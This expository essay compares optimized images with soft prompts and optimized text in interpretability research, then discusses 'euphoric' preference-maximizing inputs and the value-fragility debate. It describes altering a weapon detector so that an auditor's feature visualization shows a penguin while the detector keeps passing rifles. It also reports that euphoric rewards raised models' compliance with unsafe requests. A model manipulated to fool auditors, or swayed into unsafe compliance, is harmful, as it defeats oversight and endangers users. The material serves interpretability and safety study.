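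## Optimized images compared with optimized text inputs

Researchers optimized inputs for image networks long before anyone trained a soft prompt. They often do this to find out what a single unit in a network responds to, and the resulting pictures are often recognizable, such as the spotted shell of a ladybug. Soft prompts are rarely readable. The recognizable pictures come from searches with strong constraints, while soft prompts usually come from searches with none, so this difference doesn't show that image networks have learned clearer concepts than language models.

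### From noise to recognizable pictures

The method is called activation maximization. Let a(x) be the activation of a chosen unit when the network receives the image x. With the network's weights fixed, the search looks for

x* = the x that maximizes a(x),

and it repeats the step

x ← x + η × (gradient of a with respect to x),

where η is again the size of the move. This is the same procedure as prompt tuning, except that the input is an array of pixels and the goal is a strong activation instead of correct answers. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply it both to units inside the network and to the output units for whole classes. For the output units, they maximize the class's raw score and not its probability, because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

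A search that starts from random pixels with no other constraint usually ends in noise and fine repeating patterns that still activate the unit strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, relate these patterns to adversarial examples. They don't fully understand why the patterns form, but think it is partly because layers that skip or merge positions put a checkerboard pattern into the gradient. After a long search, the image also shows some of what the unit detects in real images, but the noise dominates.

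Researchers have tried many ways to suppress the noise. They can penalize differences between neighboring pixels or blur the image at each step, although this also removes real edges. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that a pattern must work in many positions. They can also search over the inputs of a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images.

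Another approach uses the Fourier transform to describe the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Olah and colleagues rescale the waves so that fine patterns have no advantage, then adjust the waves instead of the pixels. This changes which local maximum the search reaches, but not which images are local maxima. Magnitude-constrained optimization, a method from 2023, fixes the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and optimizes only the phases.

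Adversarial training changes the network rather than the search. It alters training images to fool the network, then trains the network to classify them correctly. Gradient ascent on a network trained this way tends to produce recognizable shapes and relies much less on other constraints.

### How much of the picture comes from the prior

A constraint that favors natural-looking images is often called a prior, and a strong prior can supply part of the picture. Olah and colleagues warn that when the prior is a trained generator, it may be unclear what came from the generator and what from the network under study. For example, a generator that has learned to draw dogs might add a whole dog to the picture for a unit that responds only to fur.

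A prior that fixes an image's Fourier magnitudes sets about half of its numbers before the search begins, because an image of N numbers has about N/2 magnitudes and N/2 phases. But the phases determine most of the edges and shapes, so much of what a person recognizes still depends on the search.

One way to separate the prior's contribution from the network's is to keep the prior and change the network. Zhu and Cangelosi used the same Fourier method on four classifiers. For the ladybug class, all four produced images with red and black spots, but the smallest network's images showed clusters of several ladybugs, while a vision transformer's had more diffuse shapes. Since the prior was the same, the networks must have contributed to these differences. However, these descriptions are the researchers' own impressions, and they didn't ask other people to identify the pictures.

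Researchers can also keep the prior and the network and change the target. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) did this with magnitude-constrained optimization in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. They found the six neurons that contributed most to a classifier's decision about a photo, optimized a new image to activate them, and checked whether the classifier put both images in the same class. The classes matched 92% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but only 11% of the time for a vision transformer. The vision transformer's rate rose to 99% when the targets were six features from a sparse autoencoder instead of six neurons.

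The prior alone therefore didn't put the class into the picture. But the test uses only the classifier's output, so a noise image that activated the right neurons could also pass. The test measures whether the picture contains what the network uses, not whether a person can see it.

A recognizable picture can also show only part of what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose optimized image looks like the top of a dog's head. When they produced several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The unit also responded to a photo of a spoon with a similar texture and color. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single picture could have described it.

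### Altering a network to change its picture

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, altered networks so that activation maximization would end at a picture of their choice. Let q be the image in the form that the search adjusts, such as a set of Fourier coefficients, and let q_t be the chosen picture. In a region that connects the usual starting points to q_t, they trained the unit's activation to follow

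C − (γ/2) × ‖q_t − q‖²,

where C and γ are constants. This is a smooth hill with its top at q_t. Its gradient is γ(q_t − q), which points straight at the chosen picture from anywhere on the hill. A step of size ε moves q to

(1 − εγ) × q + εγ × q_t,

so each step multiplies the distance to q_t by 1 − εγ. If εγ is 0.1, only 0.5% of the distance remains after 50 steps.

A second term in the training loss keeps the network's activations on real images close to their original values. The two goals conflict less than one might expect, because the search starts from random noise and passes mostly through images unlike any photo.

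Bareeva and colleagues altered ResNet-50 so that the optimized image for the class "wolf spider" resembled a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The image showed the dog's eyes and fur and the ball's green color, but not the original photo's layout. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. Larger networks lost less accuracy when altered. In a family of smaller classifiers, the narrowest versions lost 30 to 51 percentage points, while versions eight times as wide lost 2 to 5.

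They also built a weapon detector that wrongly treats assault rifles as harmless. An auditor who visualized the feature behind these decisions would see a rifle and might discover the flaw. After the alteration, the auditor would see a penguin, although the feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly.

This resembles waywardness in soft prompts. In both cases, a person's interpretation is unrelated to what the feature or prompt does, the system works almost as well as before, and performance drops less in larger models. Khashabi and colleagues searched for an input with misleading nearest tokens without changing the model, while Bareeva and colleagues altered the model and used the same search as before. The altered network's picture does look like a penguin, but it is a mistake to assume that the search ended at something typical of the feature. With a wayward prompt, the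 mistake is to assume that the nearest tokens describe the vectors.

Altering a network also requires write access to its weights and a rough idea of where the auditor's search will start, whereas a wayward prompt requires no change to the model.

Testing with real inputs can expose both kinds of deception. Bareeva and colleagues compared the 100 test images that most activated the rifle feature before the alteration with the top 100 after it. About 91 images appeared in both sets, and none showed the penguin species in the chosen picture. Running a wayward prompt's nearest tokens as an ordinary prompt similarly compares the reading with actual behavior.

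### Free vectors for single neurons

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) ran the closest text equivalent of an unconstrained pixel search. For each of 924 neurons in BERT, they optimized one input vector that didn't have to match a word. For comparison, they tried every token in the vocabulary and recorded the one that activated each neuron most.

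| Average over the neurons | Optimized input | Best token |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Cosine with the nearest token | 0.124 | 1 |

The optimized input vectors were only 1.3 times as long as those of the best tokens but produced 33 times the activation. Their nearest tokens were almost useless as descriptions, because for 99.7% of the neurons the nearest token was not the one that activated the neuron most.

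A cosine this low is no better than chance. The earlier formula for a random direction gives a chance level of 0.164 for BERT's 30,522 tokens and 768 dimensions. Baeumel and colleagues also report that about half of all tokens have a cosine of 0.1 to 0.2 with "sofa", so an optimized input is typically no closer to its nearest token than "sofa" is to an ordinary unrelated word.

Baeumel and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that single neurons don't encode words, though they mention that the inputs could be adversarial. Work on images makes the adversarial explanation more plausible, because unconstrained pixel searches produce noise even for units that respond to dogs or ladybugs. An unreadable optimized input therefore can't show that a neuron has no readable meaning. The low activation from the best token is better evidence, but it covers only single words without context.

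The nearest token became much more informative when the goal involved many neurons. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues selected the 250 neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation for any word, and optimized a free input for all 250 together. The nearest token was the original word in 67% of cases, and in none when they used 10 neurons. Because they had used the word to choose the neurons, this result tests the method and doesn't reveal anything new about BERT. It does show that a free vector can end up nearest to the right word without any prior if the goal is specific enough.

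### Mixtures of tokens

A search can optimize a free vector and round it to the nearest word at the end, or it can work with mixtures of tokens and gradually force each mixture to become a single token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, compared both approaches on Imaginet, a small model trained on image captions. Their free vectors ended at an average cosine of 0.24 with the nearest word. After rounding, they activated the model's neurons less than the best passages in the captions did.

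The search worked better with mixtures, in which each position held a weighted average of all the words' embeddings, with positive weights that added up to 1. It used a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which added random noise to the weights and slowly lowered a temperature setting to concentrate the weight on one word at each position. For one neuron, the best five words in the captions were "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4. The search found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", which reached 64.5. For another neuron, the captions suggested a link to horse racing, while the search also found words about motorcycles.

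*What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) tried the same technique on BERT, and it often failed. The search started from sentences that already activated the chosen neuron strongly, yet it frequently ended with a lower activation. In one example, the best token was "hands", but it had little weight in the early mixtures, and the search ruled it out as the temperature fell. In another, a neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the tokens closest to "for". If neighboring tokens have such different effects, the gradient at a mixture may be a poor guide to the effect of any token in it.

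The technique worked better when Bäuerle and Wexler searched for an input that reproduced the activations of a whole layer. The search recovered most of the original sentence from the early layers. From some layers it returned related words, such as "interests" for "duties" and "venues" for "sites". Like the experiment with groups of neurons, this suggests that the technique struggles with single neurons partly because many very different inputs can activate one neuron, while far fewer can reproduce a whole layer's activations.

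Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, used mixtures of tokens to find a label for a feature rather than an input that activates it. A language model receives a text and a candidate label and predicts which words in the text the feature responds to. Gradient descent then adjusts the label to improve the predictions. One penalty discourages labels that mix many tokens, and another discourages tokens that would be unlikely in that position.

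For the animal, number and Chinese features, the search returned "animal", "number" and the Chinese word for "Chinese". For mammals, it first returned "animal", then "mamm" once the training text contained enough other animals. It failed for palindromes, which the model couldn't recognize even when given the correct label. These features were artificial, and Schulz and Fallows tuned the penalties for each case. Still, the experiment shows that gradient descent can end at a readable token if the loss penalizes distance from such tokens during the search.

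### Searches over real tokens

Newer methods avoid rounding by changing one real token at a time. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, look for text that maximizes

(activation of the feature) − λ × (average cross-entropy of the tokens).

The cross-entropy of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns it given the preceding text, so fluent text has a low average cross-entropy. Twelve-token passages from the Pile average 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The weight λ sets the importance of fluency.

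The search keeps one prompt for each of eight values of λ. In each round, it uses the gradient to list 512 promising replacement tokens at each position. It then tries 32 single-token changes to each prompt and keeps the best result for each λ. This produces a series of prompts, from the most fluent to those that activate the feature most strongly. For one neuron in Pythia 12B, the activation rose from 2.6 at a cross-entropy of 4.4 to 5.9 at 7.6 and 6.7 at 12.0, where the prompt was gibberish.

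Thompson and colleagues studied another neuron in more detail. It responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "Exsample", and responded strongly to combinations like "ie example, if". At a cross-entropy of about 4, the optimized prompts activated it 1 to 1.5 units more than passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile did. But the results depended heavily on the random start, with the strongest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs. Many unrelated prompts also activated the neuron at levels below 5, so its strongest inputs show only part of what it does, as with the unit that seemed to detect dogs' heads.

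For random directions in the model's activations, Thompson and colleagues got slightly stronger activations by searching 100 million tokens of existing text than by optimizing prompts that had to stay reasonably fluent. Some of the benefit of optimization therefore seems to come from using prompts unlike ordinary text.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested such methods in *ContextBench* on 205 sparse autoencoder features, among other tasks. They also added a step to make the text more fluent. Every 15 rounds, this step keeps the tokens that activate the feature most, plus some random ones, and a text diffusion model fills in the rest. They compare this to a projection onto fluent text. Unlike nearest-token projection, it accounts for the surrounding words and keeps the most important tokens.

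With this step, the search activated 60% of the features more strongly than the original method did, and 97% of them more strongly than the best passages from training text did. These figures include only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The upper limit allows very improbable text, since at 9 the typical token has a probability of about 1 in 8,000. The optimized prompts also corrected some descriptions. For one feature, the best training passages mentioned recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more.

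*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) builds several prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then improves them with a mixture of gradient-guided and high-probability replacements. In a test on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, it beat the method of Thompson and colleagues on 79% of the features. On 70%, it beat greedy coordinate gradient, which makes gradient-guided replacements without regard for fluency.

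The two benchmarks give different results for the older methods. Thompson and colleagues' search beat greedy coordinate gradient on 92% of the features in *ContextBench* but on only 37% in *ADAPT*. The scoring probably explains much of this difference. *ContextBench* counts only outputs within its fluency range, which excludes most of what greedy coordinate gradient produces. *ADAPT* compares activations regardless of fluency and gave greedy coordinate gradient six independent attempts.

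Cardoso and colleagues also tested whether fluent prompts are easier to interpret. Three people rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how clearly prompts for 60 features showed each feature's pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to greedy coordinate gradient barely changed the ratings. Without the penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.645).

The raters, one of whom was an author, saw a description of the feature and examples of real text. The ratings therefore measure whether people can find a known pattern in a prompt, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Cardoso and colleagues also had people rate prompts made with only one penalty strength. But the result is plausible, because a list of words can be ungrammatical and still clear, like the one about calzone and pizzas.

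### What rounding removes

An ordinary image file stores each color value of a pixel in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. Neighboring levels are 1/255 of the range apart, so rounding to the nearest level moves a value by at most 1/510 of the range. Rounding a soft prompt to its nearest tokens changes it far more. If a vector's cosine with its nearest token is 0.3, replacing it with the token discards 91% of its squared length, even if we rescale the token for the best fit.

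The same measure applies to images. If pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average square is 1/3 and the average squared rounding error is (1/255)²/12, so the share lost is about 4 parts in a million.

| Input | Cosine with its rounded version | Share of squared length lost |
|---|---|---|
| Image with 8-bit pixels | almost 1 | 0.0004% |
| GPT-OSS mathematics prompt | 0.999 | 0.2% |
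| Typical soft prompt vector in five other models | about 0.3 | 91% |
| Free vectors in Imaginet | 0.24 | 94% |
| Free inputs for single BERT neurons | 0.124 | 98.5% |

But the share lost doesn't determine how much of the effect survives. The GPT-OSS prompt would lose only 0.2% by this measure, but rounding would mostly return the random tokens that training started from, which had almost no effect. Image networks can also be very sensitive to small changes in certain directions, as adversarial examples show, but the errors from rounding pixels are tiny and don't tend to fall in those directions.

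The gaps between tokens also make gradients less reliable in a search over real tokens. Cardoso and colleagues found that the replacements that improved a prompt were spread almost evenly across the 1,024 candidates the gradient ranked highest. The largest improvements came more often from near the top of that ranking, so the gradient was noisy but still of some use.

### The same constraints in pictures and text

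Natural-image priors and fluency priors play the same part, since both keep the search near inputs that people know how to interpret. Most constraints on images have a counterpart in text:

| Constraint | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | Free pixels | Free vectors, including ordinary soft prompts |
| Penalty on unnatural inputs | Differences between neighboring pixels | Cross-entropy |
| Restricted form | Fixed Fourier magnitudes | Real tokens only |
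| Variation during the search | Small shifts and rotations | Sentence frames that change during training |
| Help from a generator | Network that produces realistic images | Diffusion model that fills in words |
| Real examples only | Strongest images in a dataset | Strongest passages in a corpus |

An ordinary soft prompt belongs in the first row, where images are unreadable too. The clear pictures usually contrasted with meaningless soft prompts belong in a different row. Images and text differ much less under similar constraints, since searches over real tokens also find recognizable patterns, such as words for food or phrases that introduce an example. An unreadable soft prompt is therefore weak evidence that a language model lacks clear concepts.

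Requiring valid pixels restricts an image search less than requiring real tokens restricts a text search. Almost any array of 8-bit pixels is a valid image, but most are noise, so a pixel search needs a further prior. Restricting a text search to real tokens rules out almost every vector and leaves only units that people know. This may be why adding a fluency penalty improved the ratings in *ADAPT* so little.

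### Differences in the network and in the reader

Some of the remaining differences lie in the networks. An image network trains on photos whose brightness and colors vary almost continuously, so its training covers many small changes to an input. A text-only language model never trains on the vectors between token embeddings. Neighboring tokens can also have very different effects, as Bäuerle and Wexler found with "for". The noise in unconstrained pictures also comes partly from the network, since adversarial training reduces it without any change in the viewer.

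A language model can use the learned vectors as they are, so they need rounding to tokens only for a person to read them. How much is lost in rounding depends on the network, because its training determined how far apart the token vectors are.

A person can look at any array of pixels, because a screen turns the numbers directly into light. Baeumel and colleagues point out that language has no equivalent. We could draw the 768 numbers of a BERT vector as a row of gray squares, but nobody has learned what such patterns mean. Even an input people can see may not be informative, since they can look at an optimized noise image and learn almost nothing about the unit it activates.

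A vector that people can't read may still have a visible effect. For example, a learned vector near "strawberry" made an image generator draw a sombrero.

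## One preference maximized through text, images and free vectors

The image and text searches compared so far had different goals and ran on different networks, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the input's form. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a paper from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Ren, Li and colleagues pursued one goal with three kinds of input. They searched for written text, images and soft prompts that a model would choose over almost anything else, and they call the results "euphorics". Reversing the search gives "dysphorics", which the model ranks below almost anything else.

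Ren and colleagues write that current AI systems are not necessarily conscious, although the names suggest feelings. They study "functional wellbeing", meaning that a model behaves as though some experiences were good for it and others bad. A preference here is only a consistent pattern in a model's choices.

### How choices become a score

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical assessment of this study and two similar ones, describes how the researchers measured preferences. They put two conversations into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" The model could only answer A or B. The researchers then used many such answers to fit a score for each experience.

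The fit assumes that the value of an option varies between comparisons, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing A over B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If A has a mean of 2, B has a mean of 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses A 76% of the time. A separate procedure sets the zero point between good and bad experiences. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversations in which users reflect on something good in their lives scored +2.30, and attempts to get around its safety rules scored −1.63.

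The search for euphorics uses the same kind of choice. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, quotes Ren as saying that the search optimizes one thing, whether the model prefers A or B. This training signal weakens as the new input wins more often. If the loss is −log P, where P is the probability that the model chooses the new input, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of that choice has size 1 − P. An input that already wins 99% of its comparisons gives a gradient of size 0.01, compared with 0.5 for an even match.

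*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests how AI systems respond when asked to rebuild the method in its inverted form. It describes a buffer that adds the strongest inputs found so far to the set of comparisons. New inputs therefore face harder competition as the search continues, and the search has no natural stopping point.

### Pleasant scenes and noise

Ren and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce text strings that a model would favor in a hypothetical comparison. One string for Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, begins "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves, gentle breeze" and continues with children's laughter, fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea. The Center for AI Safety reports that models prefer descriptions like this to curing cancer. In some contrived settings, they also choose the string over saving a human life.

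The search that produced these scenes used what Ren and colleagues call a feasibility constraint. In *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, an opinion essay on the paper, theposthumanist explains that the text had to describe something that could plausibly happen. Without this constraint, the search produced text that looked alien.

For images, the search adjusts the pixels of a 256 × 256 picture by gradient descent. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, describes the search on Qwen 2.5 VL 72B. It started from random noise, which scored about −2. By about step 75 of 500, the score had passed that of the best natural image, and it leveled off near +4.5. To a person, the finished pictures still look like noise. The models describe them as kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman with a laughing baby, or a Buddha in a lush garden.

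Pixel searches without a prior for natural images usually end in noise, so the difference between the optimized images and the optimized text comes mostly from the constraints on each search. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) also optimized pictures for vision-language models' choices, but used an image generator to make the changes. The edits made models substantially more likely to select a picture, and the researchers could extract recurring visual themes from them.

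The soft-prompt form puts the learned vectors into the system message. They complete a sentence that, according to micahbornfree's *The Week Outcry Woke Up*, begins "Your consistent internal state is". The model is later asked about its current state.

micahbornfree, who builds a small chatbot for activists, made several attempts to train eight such vectors. The fifth attempt introduced them as an activist worldview. The vectors won every comparison in a held-out test, but the chatbot's score on the paper's wellbeing index, measured on twenty conversations, didn't rise at all. For the sixth attempt, micahbornfree changed only the introduction, to "Your current state is", and the index rose from 0.85 to 0.95.

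The index is the share of conversations that don't come out as clearly negative, so the change is from 17 to 19 out of twenty. With one run for each wording, the difference could easily come from the random start. The two sets of vectors had a cosine of only about 0.05. micahbornfree takes this as a sign that the wording changed the concept they encode, but soft prompts for the same task also differ when they start from different random numbers. Several runs with each wording would show whether the wording matters.

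The fifth attempt also shows that a soft prompt can win every training comparison without changing anything else the researchers care about.

### Whether the three forms are equally strong

| Form | Search | What a person sees | Reported strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Reinforcement learning, limited to feasible scenes | A pleasant everyday scene | Chosen over curing cancer |
| Image | Gradient descent on pixels, starting from noise | Noise | Above 97–100% of 644 written descriptions |
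| Soft prompt (micahbornfree's version) | Comparisons involving eight learned vectors | Nothing readable | Index up from 0.85 to 0.95 in one run, unchanged in another |

These results don't show which form is strongest, because they come from different models and the three inputs have different roles in the test. The text describes an event that might happen, the image is something the model is shown, and the introduction to the soft prompt presents the vectors as the model's own state.

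The ranking of images against written descriptions mixes two of these parts. The noise images rank above the statement that someone has cured cancer, but the model is processing the picture itself and only reading a report of the cure. Many people would say that a sunny afternoon with friends made them happier than reading a headline about a cancer cure, yet they would give up the afternoon for the cure. The ranking would be stronger evidence of alien preferences if the question made clear that choosing the picture meant giving up the cure.

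The forms also give the search very different amounts of freedom. A string of 80 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 1,400 bits. A color picture of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values of 8 bits each, or about 1.6 million bits. Eight vectors of 4,096 numbers would hold roughly 33,000 bits at the rate Tarasov and colleagues measured. More freedom makes a higher score possible but doesn't guarantee one. A vision-language model accepts all three forms, so comparing them on one model, with the same question and equal computing time, could show which scores highest.

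### Effects beyond the training question

The noise images changed more than the choices they were optimized for. According to *AI "Euphorics" Experiments*, the model's rating of its own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and the wellbeing index from 79.3% to 96.3%. Scores on five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, conversation, instruction following and programming didn't fall meaningfully, so the images don't seem to work by confusing the model in general.

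In another test, a model chose repeatedly among four unlabeled options, which led to euphoric images, good natural images, poor natural ones or dysphoric ones. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. These shares don't show how much the optimization added, since a model might also favor the best of four ordinary sets of pictures. When the researchers offered euphoric images as a reward, models complied with unsafe requests more often, usually by less than 5 percentage points.

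The images had little or no effect on models other than the one they were made for, so whatever raises their scores so far above those of natural images seems to be specific to that model.

Ren and colleagues argue that if an input optimized for one measure also changes the others, the measures probably reflect a shared property. Williams accepts that the studies found internal states that influence behavior, but argues that they don't distinguish pleasure and pain from related things such as preferences, value judgments and role-play. The philosopher Jeff Sebo makes a similar point to Gioino, saying the system may be playing a character and expressing what a helpful assistant would feel.

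This doubt applies especially to the soft-prompt version, because its system message describes the vectors as the model's internal state. A happier answer could just be compliance with that message. Replacing the vectors with words such as "calm and content" would show how much a written claim about the model's state affects its answers by itself. A similar test for the images could use ordinary pictures that match the model's descriptions of them. A model that interprets an image as showing kittens may write more cheerful text for the same reason that it would after a real photo of kittens.

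The researchers advise against further work on dysphorics without broad agreement in the field, because nobody knows whether models have experiences that matter morally. According to theposthumanist, they also used 2,000 GPU hours to give the affected models euphoric inputs as compensation.

### From a strange optimum to learned values

The Center for AI Safety concludes from these results that blindly maximizing AI preferences is unlikely to produce outcomes that people want. In the paper, Ren and colleagues warn that a model trained only to be positive might express pleasure at human suffering.

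This continues an argument from *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that human values have many parts and that a future guided by all but one of them could be nearly worthless. In one of his examples, a civilization without boredom might find its best experience and repeat it forever.

Applied to machine learning, the worry is that a model's learned idea of what is good will be accurate for familiar cases and wrong for unfamiliar ones. Write the learned score of a plan as

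learned score = true value + error.

Choosing the plan with the highest learned score favors plans with high true value, but also plans with large positive errors. How bad this is depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that true values and errors are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 respectively. A plan with a learned score of 5 then has an expected true value of 4, so choosing the highest score still works well. Suppose instead that, out of a million plans, one is a disaster that scores 100 and the rest have accurate scores of 10. A search through all the plans will always pick the disaster.

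The high scores for noise images may reflect a strange preference rather than a mistaken estimate. The images look like errors of the second kind because they score higher than every natural image, though people see no kittens in them. But unlike a concept such as "kitten", a preference has no standard outside the model that determines what it ought to be.

The models' descriptions of the images also suggest that misperception is part of the problem. Most people would recognize a preference for kittens and laughing babies, and the search may have found noise that the model mistakes for them. Misperception can't be the whole explanation if the natural images included equally appealing subjects, because the noise scored higher than all of them. A system that maximized the score would go wrong either way, but better vision would help only with the misperception.

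Faulty vision can't explain the text euphorics. They describe things people find pleasant, such as sunlight, friends and fresh bread. But if the comparison means what it appears to mean, the model ranks these things against a cure for cancer differently than people would. In that case, a model can learn what people find pleasant and still weigh it badly against other goods.

### Generated faces and the difference between sampling and maximizing

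Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that AI may be able to learn human values well enough that the remaining errors do little harm. She compared values to faces, which are also complicated, and a picture of a face looks badly wrong without a nose. Image generators learned to produce convincing faces without anyone listing the necessary parts.

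The usual reply is that a generator samples typical faces rather than searching for the most face-like image possible. Its outputs stay close to its training data, where it is most accurate. A search for the image that most strongly activates a face detector isn't constrained to stay near that data. We therefore can't conclude from the success of generated faces that a system could safely maximize what it has learned.

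One answer is that a capable system needn't maximize anything so thoroughly. It could propose a few plans of the kind a sensible person might propose and pick the best one. If it draws n plans at random, the chance that the winner belongs to some bad set B is at most the chance that any of the n does, so

P(winner is in B) ≤ n × P(one random plan is in B).

In the example with a million plans, picking the best of 100 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to the disaster. That is much better than a full search, but a system that made 10,000 such choices could still hit it about once on average.

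Another way to stay near typical plans is to penalize departures from them. Let p(x) be the probability of plan x under a model of what people ordinarily do, and choose the distribution q that maximizes

(average learned score under q) − λ × KL(q ‖ p).

The best q gives each plan a probability proportional to p(x) × exp(score(x)/λ). In the same example, the disaster has a probability of 0.8% when λ = 10 and 98.5% when λ = 5. Sampling and maximizing are thus two ends of a scale, and a modest change in λ can move a system from one to the other. We can't tell where the danger begins without knowing how large the rare errors are, and nobody knows that for a learned idea of human values.

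Grace's example is evidence that models can learn complicated concepts, though the noise images suggest that strong optimization can defeat what they have learned. The two sides disagree mainly about how much optimization future systems will apply to their learned values. Developers have reason to increase it, since systems that search harder for good plans will often find better ones. They also have reason to stop before the plans turn bad, if they can tell when that happens.

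The four-option test is slight evidence against the hope that a system would avoid inputs that exploit its own scoring. An outside program with access to the models' weights found the noise images, but once the images were among the options, the models kept choosing them, though nothing in the test indicated to them that the images had been designed to exploit their scoring.

### What soft prompts add to the argument

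Most soft prompts provide little evidence in this dispute, because researchers train them to make a model do a task well. In a prompt that gets GPT-2 to classify film reviews, the vectors cause the right answers. GPT-2 never evaluates them as an example of anything, such as the best possible film or the most positive review. If their nearest tokens spell out a line of C++ code, that isn't evidence of what the model would choose if it maximized a concept.

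The euphoric soft prompts are a partial exception, since the search maximizes the model's preference for them. But the search can still choose inputs that no user could type. An AI system that acts through messages, purchases or computer code can't normally write arbitrary vectors into its own input layer, so the worst vector may not correspond to any plan it could carry out. The noise images are more realistic, because anyone can upload a picture.

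Free vectors can steer even a network with random weights, so a high score may depend on what the optimizer stored in the vectors as well as on a concept the model had learned.

A strange input can also have ordinary effects. The mathematics prompt of Zhang and colleagues reads mostly as random tokens, yet it makes a model check its calculations. The noise images left test scores nearly unchanged. The argument about values depends on whether outcomes get worse by human standards as the learned score goes up, and the look of the input is poor evidence about that.

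### A direct test

An experiment on the dispute would need a concept that people can judge independently, and outputs they can read. One candidate is how good a plan, such as a town's budget, is for the people it affects. A model would score the plans, and the experimenters would raise the learned score step by step. They could start with single samples, continue with the best of 10, 100 and 10,000, and end with reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty for untypical plans. People who didn't know the scores or the method would rate the results.

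If the human ratings rose with the learned score and then leveled off, that would support Grace's side. If they fell below the ratings of ordinary samples, that would support Yudkowsky's, and the point where they began to fall would show how far the learned concept can be optimized before the results get worse. Repeating the test on larger models would show whether that point comes later as models improve.

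A soft prompt could serve as the strongest optimizer in such a test. The experimenters would train its vectors so that the model writes plans with the highest possible learned score, then ask people to judge only the plans. The control would be a written prompt tuned to reach the same score. If both prompts led to equally good plans, the strangeness of the vectors would not matter. If the soft prompt's plans were worse, optimizing free vectors would have exposed errors in the learned concept that tuning words to the same score did not.

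The test should also include a condition in which the model itself searches, as an agent with a goal and a limited budget. Gradient descent through the weights can find errors that an agent without access to the weights might never encounter. A failure that appeared only under gradient descent would therefore matter more for defending against attackers than for the claim that AI systems will go astray by pursuing what they have learned to value.
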